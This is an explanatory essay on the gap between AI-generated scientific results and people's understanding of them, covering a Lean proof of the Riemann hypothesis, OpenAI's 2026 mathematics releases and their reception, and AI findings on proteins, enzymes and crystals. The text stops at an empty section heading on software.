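Suppose the polynomial has degree 1,000 and is zero ten times over at each solution, as (x − 3)¹⁰ is zero ten times over at 3. A nonzero polynomial can't have more zeros than its degree, counting repeats, so the equation has at most 100 solutions. If each solution counted only once, the limit would be 1,000. The method therefore depends on making each solution count many times, which means giving it a high "multiplicity", without raising the degree too much.

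Mathematicians detect multiplicity by differentiating the polynomial and checking whether the result is still zero. But whole numbers have no obvious derivative, so mathematicians could not simply apply Stepanov's method to the ordinary primes. The new proof imitates multiplicity with a chain of theta lifts, operations that turn one automorphic form, a kind of highly symmetric function, into another. For a sum over primes up to X, the chain has about √X lifts, so a sum up to a million needs about a thousand. Alpöge credits Claude with the idea of using a chain of this length and thinks the idea will astonish other mathematicians.

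*Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026), a working guide that deals only with the zeta function, is the fullest account in ordinary mathematical language. Rubinstein posted 164 pages the day after the release and 265 pages the next day. Rubinstein derives the Riemann hypothesis from one main inequality, (M), and two estimates for Dirichlet characters, the repeating patterns of numbers that define Dirichlet L-functions. The two estimates are proved from published theorems.

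Inequality (M) gives an upper limit for a weighted sum over powers of primes. Mathematicians have known since the early twentieth century how such a limit can control the zeros. A zero to the right of the line makes sums over primes swing too far above and below their expected values. A strong enough upper limit rules out the upward swings, so the zero can't exist. Zeros off the line come in pairs, one on each side, so there can't be any on the left either.

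Experts can therefore explain what the proof is meant to do, which older method it resembles and how the last step leads to the Riemann hypothesis. Rubinstein has also worked out the simplest case of the construction in full. Experts can't yet explain in their own terms why (M) is true. The guide reduces it to thirteen hypotheses in classical language but proves none of them outright, although the Lean code contains a complete proof.

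People may understand even the explained parts less well than the guide suggests, because Rubinstein wrote it with help from Claude and two other AI systems. Alpöge cannot easily explain the rest. He chose the general direction and found a simpler setting for testing ideas, but Claude got ahead of him near the end. He knows little about some of the automorphic forms involved, and his published outline partly paraphrases Claude's summary for the steps that Claude handled best.

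On the day of the release, *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Tao, 2026) listed that day's new results from most to least "digested". First was a result on fluid flow by Alpöge and two colleagues. It too relied heavily on AI and came with a Lean proof, but the three had also written a paper for people to read.

### Mapping and shortening the code

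Without a paper, readers have to find the argument in the code. The web page *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, as a treemap* shows every module as a rectangle, with larger rectangles for longer modules. Visitors can colour the map by field of mathematics, search for a term such as "theta" or click on a module to read it. The average module has about 99 lines, but the longest chain of dependent modules is 203 modules long, so readers can't understand the proof one module at a time.

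The map also uses a blueprint by the GitHub user jae-63, who searched for names and read parts of the code to try to match each step in Alpöge's outline to the modules that carry it out. The map grades each match from clear to weak. The labels for fields of mathematics are rougher. A program guesses them from the names of the definitions that a module uses, and its guesses match a language model's reading only about half the time.

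Names in code written by AI are an unreliable guide to what the code contains. Number 10's *Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) mentions critics who found vacuous definitions, ones with no real content, among the intermediate steps. These can't make the final theorem false, but someone looking for the main idea could spend days on a module with an impressive name before noticing that it proves almost nothing.

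Shortening the proof may help more. Luke Sernau has produced a compact edition of about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original and much shorter than the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture. Reading it at normal speed would take about 53 hours, assuming ten words per line as in the earlier estimate of six years for the full code.

Sernau has also made a readable edition, which is about four times as long as the compact one because readers need meaningful names and intermediate steps that a computer does not. But even 300,000 lines would take only about five working weeks to read, and readers who want only the main ideas can skip the routine parts.

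Proof assistants make it much safer to shorten a proof. When mathematicians rewrote the classification of finite simple groups, experts had to check every new page, because a shortcut might have introduced a mistake. Anyone who cuts a lemma from a Lean proof can rerun the kernel to see whether the rest still holds, so people or AI systems can try thousands of cuts without understanding the argument. Rubinstein has already set up a separate check of a shortened proof dated 25 November, presumably Sernau's.

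A shorter proof that passes the kernel's check isn't necessarily a better explanation. A program might cut 1,000 lines by replacing a clear argument with an obscure but valid calculation. Still, the speed of the reduction suggests that there is much less to learn than the original length implied. Alpöge had predicted that others would simplify the argument drastically, perhaps at once.

People have also begun to explain the proof to one another. Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* describes how hundreds of mathematicians crowded into the main lecture theatre at Cambridge's mathematics department on 1 December, eleven days after the release, to hear Thorne, a number theorist, talk about it. By comparison, the Séminaire Bourbaki lecture on the geometric Langlands proof came almost two years after that proof appeared. A single lecture can't cover the whole argument,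 but the turnout shows that this proof, unlike most results produced by AI, will not go unread for lack of interest.

### What the proof is worth before people understand it

Mathematicians could use the theorem as soon as they trusted it. Maier notes that thousands of published results assume the Riemann hypothesis. For those that need only the versions proved in Lean, the assumption is now a theorem, and nobody has to revise the papers. In 1976, for example, Gary Miller described a fast test for prime numbers that is always right if the hypothesis holds for Dirichlet L-functions. Anyone can now rely on this test without understanding the proof of the hypothesis.

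Other results still depend on unproved assumptions. In 1967 Christopher Hooley proved a conjecture by Emil Artin about remainders on division by primes, but he assumed the Riemann hypothesis for certain Dedekind zeta functions, which the new theorems don't cover. To find out whether the new method can be extended to these functions, a person or an AI has to work with the ideas inside the proof.

Within two days, volunteers had already built something on the theorem. They combined the code with an older formal proof to obtain Robin's inequality, which states that for every n greater than 5,040, the sum of the numbers that divide n is less than

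e^γ × n × ln(ln n),

where e^γ is about 1.781. For 10,080 the sum is 39,312 and the limit is about 39,878. The number 5,040 is the last exception, with a sum of 19,344 and a limit of about 19,237. Guy Robin showed in 1984 that the inequality is equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis, so the volunteers only had to join two formal proofs together. They didn't need to know why either statement is true.

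Kevin Buzzard told The Register, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true". McBurnett (2026) quotes this remark in *After the heroes* and calls the proof a huge achievement. Landymore reports that many mathematicians doubt whether proofs like this are useful if people can't fully understand them. De Toffoli and Duede would not call the 2026 result a proof.

Others expect mathematicians to understand the proof eventually. Yates, in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), suggests that it may be mathematics' "Move 37", the move in AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol that at first baffled experts. Professional Go players did learn from such programs, though it took years.

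The number theorist Frank Calegari welcomed the proof as the start of a new era and looked forward to learning more as mathematicians "collectively come to understand it" (Persiflage (2026), in *Initial Thoughts on RH*). Calegari tells students that the goal of mathematics is understanding, and that it is not a race to prove something first by pressing a button. This is close to Buzzard's position. The two differ more over how much to celebrate before there is an explanation than over what the proof has achieved so far.

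Understanding the proof may take longer than it did for the AI results that people understood within days, because the Riemann hypothesis rules something out and its proof gives readers no new object to examine. Unlike the geometric Langlands proof, it also didn't follow a plan that experts already knew. A week before the release, forecasters still expected a proof in about 2035, according to a comment by Eliezer Yudkowsky in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Few people can therefore have prepared for one.

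The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for a proof, had not decided by early December who should get the money. Its president, Martin Bridson, told the BBC that the rules were written before AI could do such work, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Math* page.

### The human-written manuscript

A few hours after Alpöge's announcement, Ravi Vakil, a Stanford professor and president of the American Mathematical Society, posted a rival manuscript. In *Hurried Announcement*, Vakil (2026) names Alessandro Masullo as the author and describes the manuscript as "all human, with no AI". Masullo, a former student of the Stanford number theorist Brian Conrad, had worked on the 940-page manuscript for twelve years.

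Conrad had been reading the manuscript for months and sending Masullo extensive comments. Vakil had hoped to bring Masullo to Stanford for a year to improve the writing and show the proof to more experts before announcing it. Conrad told Scientific American (quoted by Number 10) that the AI proof had left them with two unattractive options, either to publish an unfinished paper or to wait and let an AI company take the credit for being first.

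Masullo's strategy is easier to outline than the AI proof's. *黎曼猜想一夜被“证明”两次，人类和AI都没赢* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology outlet APPSO, outlined it within fourteen hours of Vakil's post. Masullo starts from an exact formula by André Weil with primes on one side and zeros of the zeta function on the other. In 1998 Alain Connes rewrote this formula as the trace (similar to the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries) of an operator, but could do so only for finitely many primes at a time.

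Masullo tries to extend this to all primes. He splits the calculation into pieces and argues that all but finitely many primes contribute nothing to the trace, which leaves the case Connes had already solved. Finally, he measures distances between functions so coarsely that only zeros within a narrow strip around the line affect the result. Since the two sides of the formula must be equal and the strip can be as narrow as one likes, he concludes that no zeros lie off the line.

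IANS (2026) reports that several mathematicians found possible problems with the proof with the help of different AI models. According to 凤凰网科技's *Claude宣称攻克黎曼猜想数小时后，斯坦福数学家公布纯人类证明* (2026), Vakil updated his post about eight hours after publishing it to say that he could not vouch for the strategy. The problems would have to be resolved before anyone could accept the proof.

Calegari thought Vakil should not have posted the manuscript, because Vakil, as president of the society, would seem to be endorsing it and newspapers would present the two proofs as a battle between humans and machines. He was also sceptical of the manuscript's proof, but stressed that he had never met Masullo and was relying on what others had told him.

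In late November, mathematicians knew that one proof was correct but could not explain it. They could describe the plan of the other but had not been able to confirm that it worked. According to Mowshowitz, Masullo himself considers the manuscript far from ready. Conrad told Scientific American that it was "undergoing major revision" and that experts could not judge the method until the revision was finished. Reading its 940 pages at average speed would take about 26 hours.

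## OpenAI's releases of autumn 2026

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis drew hundreds of people to a lecture, but few results are famous enough to do that. In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI released hundreds of results within two months. Mathematicians had to work out who would read which results and how much of the reading OpenAI should pay for.

### The Navier–Stokes proof

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how the velocity u and pressure p of a fluid change over time:

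∂u/∂t + (u · ∇)u = −∇p + ν∆u + f, with ∇ · u = 0.

The term (u · ∇)u represents the fluid carrying its own motion along, which can concentrate speed in smaller and smaller regions. Viscosity, ν∆u, evens the speed out, and f is any outside force, such as stirring. The Millennium Prize problem is whether a smooth three-dimensional flow always stays smooth or can "blow up", reaching infinite speed in a finite time. For example, if the top speed were 1/(T − t), it would be 10 when a tenth of a second remained before time T, and 1,000 when a thousandth of a second remained.

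On 8 September OpenAI announced a proof that a flow can blow up under a smooth outside force, which the prize rules allow. According to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026), about 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours. If they all worked the whole time, that is 880,000 agent-hours, as many hours as a person works in about 440 years.

Mathematicians first argued more about who deserved credit for the proof than about how it worked. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI the End of Math As We Know It?* (2026) describes an immediate controversy over authorship and standards. Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work with Levent Alpöge. OpenAI denies having seen that work and says Buckmaster's prompts to its coding tool in the previous two months could not have influenced its model.

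On 20 November Buckmaster and Alpöge released a heavily AI-assisted proof that a flow can blow up with no outside force. With Matei Coiculescu they did the same for the Euler equations, which leave out viscosity. The unforced result is more striking because the fluid has to concentrate its own motion. It came 73 days after OpenAI's proof, but Buckmaster and Alpöge had started before OpenAI's announcement, so the interval is a poor guide to how long a newcomer would need to understand OpenAI's argument. Tao ranked this work as the best digested of that day's new results.

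### The October release

OpenAI began training the model behind the Navier–Stokes proof on 28 August. By 21 September the model had solved more than 100 other open problems, at a pace that surprised the company's mathematicians, according to OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*. On 6 October OpenAI published 722 papers on 372 problems.

These results needed far less computing than the Navier–Stokes proof. Dent (2026) reports in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that most came from a single prompt to a single agent. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* puts the average at about three hours of ChatGPT Pro, the company's premium service.

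According to Leech and colleagues, OpenAI considered 63% of the 372 problems fully solved, or about 234, and had solved special cases of another 27%. It had tried about 4,000 problems, so the model fully solved roughly one in seventeen. Ninety of the 372 were on a list of the top 500 open problems in mathematics, as rated by AI systems.

The results cover most broad areas of mathematics. Only 78 of them are counterexamples, the kind of result that experts had found easiest to absorb earlier in the year. Most of the others are general proofs.

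Some of the papers also depend on each other. One is about a version of Hilbert's tenth problem, which is whether an algorithm can tell if a polynomial equation has a solution in fractions. A referee could check all 62 pages of it and still not know whether the theorem is true, because the paper relies on two other new results from the same release, about elliptic curves and modularity, which nobody had confirmed when Leech and colleagues wrote.

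Complete Lean proofs remove this worry, but only about 156 of the 372 problems had one after four days. By then OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired fourteen. Leech and colleagues consider repairs normal for research at this level. It is unclear how many errors a slower reading would find.

### How much there is to read

A rough estimate of the reading load can start from August, when OpenAI released solutions to ten problems in a single manuscript of 249 pages, as Quartz reported. That is about 25 pages per problem. If the October papers had the same average length, there would be

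722 × 25 = 18,050 pages.

At 400 words a page and 238 words a minute, one person could read them in about 500 hours, or thirteen working weeks. If papers on the same problem overlap a lot, it could take half as long.

Checking them would take much longer. First Proof's referees needed about a day and a half for each answer of up to 12 pages, which is at least an hour per page. At that rate, 18,050 pages would take about 18,000 hours, or nine years of full-time work. Understanding the results might take longer still. With the figure of 200 person-hours per result from the invented field of 200 specialists, the total would be

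372 × 200 = 74,400 hours.

This is not very much for mathematics as a whole. The Leiden Declaration, a statement of norms for the use of AI in mathematics, has 4,445 signatories. If they were all research mathematicians and shared the work equally, each would spend about 4 hours checking the release and 17 understanding it.

But they can't share the work equally, because few people are qualified to read any given paper. Suppose twenty specialists can follow a certain kind of argument, and each has six hours a week for new results. If they split the 200 hours of work on one result, each would spend 10 hours on it, which would take less than two weeks. Ten results appearing in their specialty at once would keep them busy for about four months, while the model could produce ten more in about 30 hours of computing.

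Money is a smaller obstacle than the shortage of specialists. At $50 an hour, 74,400 hours of specialists' time would cost about $3.7 million. Leech and colleagues guess, very roughly, that each result cost between $100 and $1,000 to produce. If all 4,000 attempts cost about the same, the whole run cost between $400,000 and $4 million. OpenAI could easily afford to pay people to understand the results, but training a new specialist takes more than a few months, however much it spends.

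### The Yang–Mills committee

On 26 October OpenAI tried to organise readers for three new results before publishing all of them: a proof of the local smoothing conjecture about waves, a refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, and a proof about quantum Yang–Mills theory. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* calls the company's manuscripts "raw research data" and describes asking outside experts to act as "shepherds", who would form groups to understand the results. The shepherds recommended a different release strategy for each result. OpenAI published the local smoothing proof at once with a Lean version, but left the Yang–Mills material to a committee.

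Yang–Mills theory describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, which holds atomic nuclei together. Physicists have used it successfully for decades without a proof that its equations define a consistent quantum theory in four dimensions (three of space and one of time). Solving the Millennium Prize problem requires such a proof and a proof of the "mass gap", meaning that the theory's lightest particle has a mass above zero. OpenAI's result covers the first part, the existence of a consistent theory.

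The committee's five members were Michael Douglas, Arthur Jaffe, Igor Klebanov, Nikita Nekrasov and the chair, David Gross, who shared a Nobel Prize for work on the strong force. Jaffe and Edward Witten had written the official description of the prize problem. On 3 November, Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) reported in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* that they were checking whether the definitions in the Lean code matched those that physicists and mathematicians use, and whether the code agreed with the informal proof.

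This was much harder than checking the statement of the Riemann hypothesis, which Mathlib already contained. The theorem has to say that a quantum theory in four dimensions satisfies the usual axioms, and it also has to tie that theory to Yang–Mills. The axioms alone are not enough, because a theory of particles that never interact satisfies them too, and mathematicians have long known how to construct one. Jaffe and Witten's description ties the theory to Yang–Mills partly by requiring it to agree with physicists' existing predictions at very short distances.

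The committee found that OpenAI's formal theorem was at first "a bit too weak" to show that the theory was Yang–Mills. Its members wrote stronger tests, which the submission passed. They had accepted the result by 25 November, thirty days after the announcement.

The committee had mainly verified the result, and most of the work of understanding it remained. Lausson (2026) reports in *Sous pression des mathématiciens, les physiciens chargés de vérifier la preuve secrète* that the informal text is 1,147 pages long. At an hour a page, five people would need almost six weeks of full-time work to referee it. The committee left the proof's validity to Lean, so its members could spend their time on what the proof established. They now plan to recruit more experts and hold meetings to help others understand the result.

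While the committee worked, nobody outside it could start reading. Lausson describes pressure from mathematicians to publish, and the committee at first planned to release only the Lean code and withhold the long text. Douglas and colleagues defend a short, fixed delay because it gives readers the proof together with an account of what it establishes. They also concede that a group should not set its own policy on delays. On 25 November they released everything they still had, marked it as unassessed and listed the problems they knew of.

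They could probably have done this from the start. Dozens of people checked the Riemann proof in a day because Alpöge had published the code, and an "unassessed" label would have warned readers without making them wait. The case for holding back the Yang–Mills proof is that outsiders running the kernel would have seen it accept a theorem too weak to solve the problem, and some would have announced that the problem was solved.

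### Why missing credit makes a proof harder to understand

The committee also found that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work the construction depends on. This is unfair to the people who did that work, and it makes the proof harder to learn.

A citation shows a reader which ideas are old. Someone who has studied the earlier paper can treat its main construction as one chunk and save their effort for what is new. In the earlier example of a proof with 50 small ideas, a reader who knew 30 of them from a cited paper would need about 27 hours for the rest. If the proof has new names for the old ideas and no citations, the same reader may spend up to 67 hours before recognising them.

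Readers who don't know the earlier paper lose even more, because it may contain what an AI's write-up lacks, such as simple examples, failed attempts and reasons for trying the method. They also miss the chance to ask its author questions.

The computer scientist Henry Yuen had this kind of difficulty with one of OpenAI's August proofs, on a problem in quantum information. He writes in *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition* that the proof starts where one of his own papers stopped, then uses techniques that he suspects specialists in two other fields already know "in some collective fashion". He thought he might be able to check the calculations in an afternoon, but he still didn't understand why anyone would have tried this approach, what wider theory it belonged to or what else it could prove. A reference to the right textbook might have answered some of these questions.

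AI could supply many of the missing references, since it searches large literatures well. But it can invent a plausible history for an idea, so a specialist would still have to confirm that the cited paper contains it.

### Which results people have taken up

Readers went first to the results that were already famous. Two days after the October release, the number theorist Frank Calegari posted a short digest of some of the papers. He described the proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis as a strong intermediate result that nobody had imagined proving without also proving the full hypothesis. The proof is 199 pages long, but its formal statement takes up only nine lines, and an outsider soon repeated the Lean check. The paper's stated contribution is to make two existing methods compatible. This gave specialists a familiar place to start, and they had worked through the argument before the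 end of the month.

Six weeks after the release, a proof of the full Riemann hypothesis, a stronger result, superseded this theorem. The specialists' work may still have been worthwhile, because the new sieve in the October proof (a way of filtering numbers by their prime factors) may be useful elsewhere. But if AI often improves its own results this quickly, people have a reason to wait before studying one, and a result that everyone expects to become obsolete may go unread.

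Researchers also explained or re-proved the matrix multiplication method and the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis within weeks. Progress was much slower on the results OpenAI announced on 26 October, which concerned quantum chromodynamics, the theory of quarks and the strong force, and the Standard Model of particle physics. A month later, the committee had assessed only the first submission, on Yang–Mills theory without quarks.

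Most of the other problems from October fall between these extremes. About 216 had no complete Lean proof when Leech and colleagues counted, so readers had to rely on refereeing. Specialists may have studied some of them without writing about it. A public record of who is reading each paper would show which ones nobody has taken up. Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026), from a meeting of 32 mathematicians on 22 and 23 October, recommends something close to this, proposing shared, curated repositories, new ways to track progress, and large collaborations that credit every participant.

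### The Leiden Declaration, the protests and OpenAI's reply

Mathematicians had started writing norms for the use of AI before these releases. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (Alper, Barany and colleagues, 2026) grew out of a 2025 conference at Leiden University and appeared on 2 June 2026, endorsed by the International Mathematical Union. Under its norms, authors should disclose the tools they used, take sole responsibility for correctness and citations, and actively look for the sources of an AI's ideas, saying so in the paper if they can't find them. The declaration also states that press releases and blog posts can't replace peer review, and that professional organisations might require a human description of any central argument that a machine produced.

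These norms work well for a mathematician who uses AI to help write a paper. They are harder to apply to hundreds of papers that no person has understood, because nobody can honestly take responsibility for the arguments.

Two days after the September announcement, Ken Ono, a mathematician who had joined an AI start-up, told about 150 people at Berkeley that students might be graduating into a profession that no longer existed. Quanta Magazine reports that the audience responded with anger and frustration. If such warnings drive students away, there will be fewer specialists to read later releases.

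Critics also published a protest, *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. OpenAI's response led to the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI), as Hairer (2026) recounts in *Why I agreed to join AGMAI*. OpenAI had proposed an advisory board, but the mathematicians it approached formed an independent group instead. AGMAI has nine unpaid members, including Timothy Gowers, Ravi Vakil and Witten, and has no power over any company's decisions.

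The group asked mathematicians what a responsible release would look like and received more than 600 replies. AGMAI's *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026) appeared on 29 September, a week before the bulk release. It treats papers that a person fully understands like any other papers, and sets separate rules for those that nobody understands yet. OpenAI said that it had drawn on this advice, but followed it only in part:

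| AGMAI's recommendation | OpenAI's release of 6 October |
|---|---|
| Publish the prompts and a summary of the reasoning for every result | Did so for ten results |
| State how many similar problems the model failed to solve | Gave the number attempted, about 4,000 |
| Formalise proofs as far as possible | Complete Lean proofs for 42% of the problems |
| Use a repository that no AI lab controls | Used its own GitHub repository and said it was exploring alternatives |
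| Credit earlier ideas and write in the usual style of a paper | Promised better citations and exposition in future releases |
| Pay for work on understanding the results, without directing it | Promised to fund workshops, conferences and special programmes |

OpenAI had little time to rewrite 722 papers in the week between the recommendations and the release. But it did not have to publish them all on one day, and it could have released the best-explained ones first. AGMAI shares some responsibility for the hurry because it had wanted significant results released as soon as possible.

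OpenAI did not accept the group's most basic request, to stop testing advanced problems on models that other scientists can't use. It replied that such tests help it build better tools for scientists, and that it was working on releasing the model. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* also reports objections to the closed model. Access to the model also matters for understanding its proofs, since a reader stuck on a step could ask it for a simpler case or a different proof.

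Even with access and funding, mathematicians need a reason to spend months explaining somebody else's theorem. The Harvard summit urged departments to change how they hire and promote, because the relative value of different kinds of work is changing quickly. Its report warns that the transition may temporarily create more work for faculty, who already have thousands of new pages to read.

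## AI findings in biology, materials and physics

Anyone can check an AI-written proof in Lean by running a kernel on it, but no program can settle in the same way whether a protein has a certain shape, a powder is a new material or a theory describes gravity. Scientists have to take measurements or, where they can't, argue about the answer.

Such findings can face two kinds of delay. An experimental delay lasts until somebody has the measurements, and a laboratory can often shorten it by buying more equipment. A comprehension delay lasts until somebody can explain the finding, or at least knows what to measure next. Any delay that would remain if every experiment finished overnight is a comprehension delay, and more equipment alone doesn't resolve it.

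| Finding | What tests have yet to show | What people have yet to understand |
|---|---|---|
| 200 million protein structures | Which of the less certain ones are right | What many of the proteins do |
| A CRISPR-like enzyme system | Whether the enzyme is active | What the system is for |
| Designed proteins that bind a target | Whether they work in cells and patients | Why most designs failed |
| 381,000 predicted crystals | Which ones laboratories can make and use | Which ones are worth making |
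| Thousands of software flaws | Whether each repair works | How to repair each flaw safely |
| A candidate theory of quantum gravity | Whether it describes nature, but no suitable experiment exists | Whether it is consistent |

### Protein structures from AlphaFold

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, which affects what it does. Laboratories often need months to determine one structure. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold can predict one in minutes from the amino acid sequence, and in July 2022 a free database of its work grew to more than 200 million predictions. Laboratories add about 15,000 measured structures a year to the public archive. At that pace, checking every prediction would take them more than 13,000 years.

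Scientists don't have to check every protein structure AlphaFold predicts, because it gives each part of a structure a confidence score. Nature reported in 2022 that about 35% of the predictions were highly accurate and another 45% were good enough for many purposes. In 2023, Thomas Terwilliger and colleagues compared such predictions with maps from X-ray experiments. Many matched closely, but even where the scores were highest, errors were about twice as large as in measured structures. About one in ten high-confidence predictions was wrong enough to mislead someone designing a drug. The researchers recommended treating the predictions as very useful hypotheses.

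The predictions have also made experiments easier. An X-ray detector records how strong the scattered waves are but not how their peaks line up, so crystallographers need a rough model of the protein to fill in the missing information. AlphaFold can often supply one. According to an analysis by the Innovation Growth Lab that Google DeepMind cites, researchers who used AlphaFold submitted over 40% more new experimental structures. AlphaFold may not have caused the whole increase, since productive laboratories may have adopted it sooner. But there is no sign that it has replaced experiments.

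Knowing a protein's shape doesn't tell biologists what the protein does, even if X-ray experiments have confirmed the shape. In 2023 Inigo Barrio-Hernandez and colleagues used software to sort the database into about 2.3 million groups of similar structures, leaving out those that resembled no other. Roughly 31% of the groups, or about 700,000, contained no protein that anyone had described. These groups are small, and together they hold about 4% of the proteins in the database. So biologists already know something about relatives of most of the proteins, but they still have hundreds of thousands of unfamiliar shapes to explain.

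### The CRISPR-like enzyme system

Explaining an unfamiliar protein usually takes both ideas and experiments. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude agents had found a previously undescribed system built around a reverse transcriptase, an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA. Constantin (2026) reports in *Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown* that the search ran for 21.5 hours without human input, used 949 agent sessions and covered 1.9 billion protein clusters. The agents found about 200,000 clusters of reverse transcriptases, scored 3,564 families of possible partner genes and sent 19 reports to people.

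Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues explain in *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays* why biologists might want help from AI agents. Ordinary software sorts sequences by features chosen in advance, so it misses oddities nobody thought to look for. Experts can spot these, but the databases double in size every four years. In this search, an agent found a repeating pattern in the raw DNA beside an unusual enzyme. It counted the repeats and searched the literature before filing its report. A specialist could probably read all 19 reports from the search in a few days.

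The system, which Anthropic calls ART, occurs in viruses that infect bacteria. It consists of the enzyme, a partner gene and 3 to 21 copies of a stretch of DNA about 200 letters long. The layout resembles CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that scientists turned into a gene-editing tool. Anthropic's scientists found that the virus copies the repeats into separate short RNAs. In published data on one virus, these RNAs made up as much as 8% of its RNA 15 minutes after infection. A virus probably wouldn't make so much of something useless, but the team had not yet shown that the enzyme does anything.

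Experiments account for part of this delay. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic's Wet Lab and the Disputed Claude Enzyme Claim* (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that human scientists perform all the laboratory work. They could take weeks or months to purify the enzyme and test whether it copies the RNAs, or to delete the repeats from the virus and see whether it still infects bacteria. If the virus grew more slowly without the repeats, somebody would still have to work out why.

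The history of CRISPR suggests that this second step can take much longer. Japanese researchers noticed the repeats in a bacterium in 1987. In 2005 several groups realised that the DNA between the repeats matched viruses, and in 2007 an experiment confirmed that it protects bacteria against them. The gene-editing tool followed in 2012. For most of the twenty years before the 2007 experiment, nobody knew what to test, partly because databases held too few viral sequences for anyone to notice the match. Today's databases are far larger, so the second step may not take as long for ART.

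Other biologists may also have had a head start. Mario Rodríguez Mestre of the University of Copenhagen says his team had already found the pattern, and Bot Mutiny reports that the team had studied the enzymes for four years. Mestre had discussed his work with Claude, but Anthropic denies having learned from those conversations. *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of coverage by MIT Technology Review, describes a widely shared post in which another biologist argued that finding a strange cluster of genes is often the easy part and that the real discovery is working out what it does. That seems right in this case, since the search took less than a day and Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system* (2026), last modified on 28 October, still describes the function as unknown.

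### Proteins that AI systems design

The purpose of a designed protein is known from the start, so it can be tested at once. On 24 November 2026 OpenAI reported that its general-purpose GPT-6 models could design proteins to stick to chosen targets, with specialised models supplying some sequences and helping to choose candidates. About 11% of the designs bound their targets in the laboratory. If every design had an independent 11% chance, testing 20 would give about a 90% chance of finding at least one that works:

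1 − 0.89²⁰ ≈ 0.90.

Some targets are much harder than others. Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* describes a similar campaign with 15 targets. More than 20% of the designs succeeded overall, but the success rate for individual targets ranged from zero to 90%. When every design for a target fails, testing more of the same kind won't help, and the designers need to understand what went wrong. For the other targets, they can discard the failures without explaining them.

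A protein that binds its target is still far from being a medicine. It may bind in the wrong place, break down in the body or harm healthy tissue, and only tests in cells, animals and eventually patients can rule this out. Rentosertib, an AI-generated drug for a lung disease, is approaching the last phase of trials after a positive second phase (Lotz and Wenzel, 2026, *Research with AI Agents*). In that second phase, doctors followed 71 patients for twelve weeks. This delay came almost entirely from the experiment itself, so neither a faster model nor a better understanding of the drug would have shortened it.

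### Predicted crystals and the A-Lab

Chemists face a similar delay with a much longer list of predicted materials. In November 2023 Amil Merchant and colleagues at Google DeepMind described GNoME, a neural network they had used to propose 2.2 million crystals. A crystal counts as stable if no mixture of other crystals made from the same atoms has lower energy. The network estimated each candidate's energy, a slower quantum-mechanical calculation checked the promising ones, and the results were used to train the network further. All 2.2 million crystals looked stable when compared with materials already on record. About 381,000 remained stable when the comparison also included the other new crystals.

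Unlike a Lean proof, the calculation leaves open whether the result can be used in practice. It assumes a perfect crystal at absolute zero, whereas a chemist has to find ingredients and a temperature that produce the crystal instead of something else. By the time the paper appeared, other laboratories had independently made 736 of GNoME's crystals, about 0.2% of 381,000. Those laboratories had their own reasons for making them, so the figure supports the accuracy of the predictions but doesn't show that anybody was using the predictions. No later count covers the whole list, and none of the crystals has yet become known for a practical use.

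Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri examined the list in 2024 and found little evidence of compounds that were new, credible and useful. Many were small variations on known materials, and some contained radioactive elements too scarce for practical use. Google DeepMind stood by the paper. Even accurate predictions can be of no interest, so a chemist has to judge which ones matter.

The A-Lab, a robotic laboratory in Berkeley, was meant to speed up the experiments. Its robots mix powders, heat them and measure how the product scatters X-rays. Software identifies the product from this pattern and chooses a new recipe if the product isn't the intended one. In a paper published alongside GNoME, Nathan Szymanski and colleagues reported that the A-Lab had made 41 of 58 target compounds in 17 days, or about 3.4 attempted targets a day. At that rate, one such laboratory would need about 300 years to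 try all 381,000 crystals, and a hundred laboratories would need about three years.

But the robots had not always made what the software reported. Robert Palgrave of University College London raised doubts within days. In a full reanalysis in 2024, Josh Leeman, Palgrave, Leslie Schoop and colleagues concluded that the A-Lab had not discovered any new materials. They thought that about two-thirds of its successes were probably known compounds in which the atoms are disordered. For example, a predicted crystal might have two metals, each with its own positions, but in a real sample the two metals often share those positions at random. The ordered and disordered versions can have very similar X-ray patterns, and the software had not properly considered the disordered version, which chemists had often made already.

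Gerbrand Ceder, who leads the A-Lab, defended the project as a demonstration of what an autonomous laboratory can do and accepted that people could analyse the X-ray patterns better. The robots had shortened the experiments, but understanding the results still took time because only specialists who knew how disorder appears in X-ray data could tell what was in the samples. A similar problem arose in 2025, when Microsoft made a compound proposed by its MatterGen model. Mikkel Juelsholt later identified it as a disordered material first reported in 1972.

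Choosing carefully which predictions to test can save more time than building robots. DeepMind identified 528 of GNoME's crystals as possible conductors of lithium ions, which might make them useful in batteries. One laboratory as fast as the A-Lab could try to make all 528 in about five months. It would then have to measure how well each one conducts, and people would have to check what it had made.

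### A measured backlog in software

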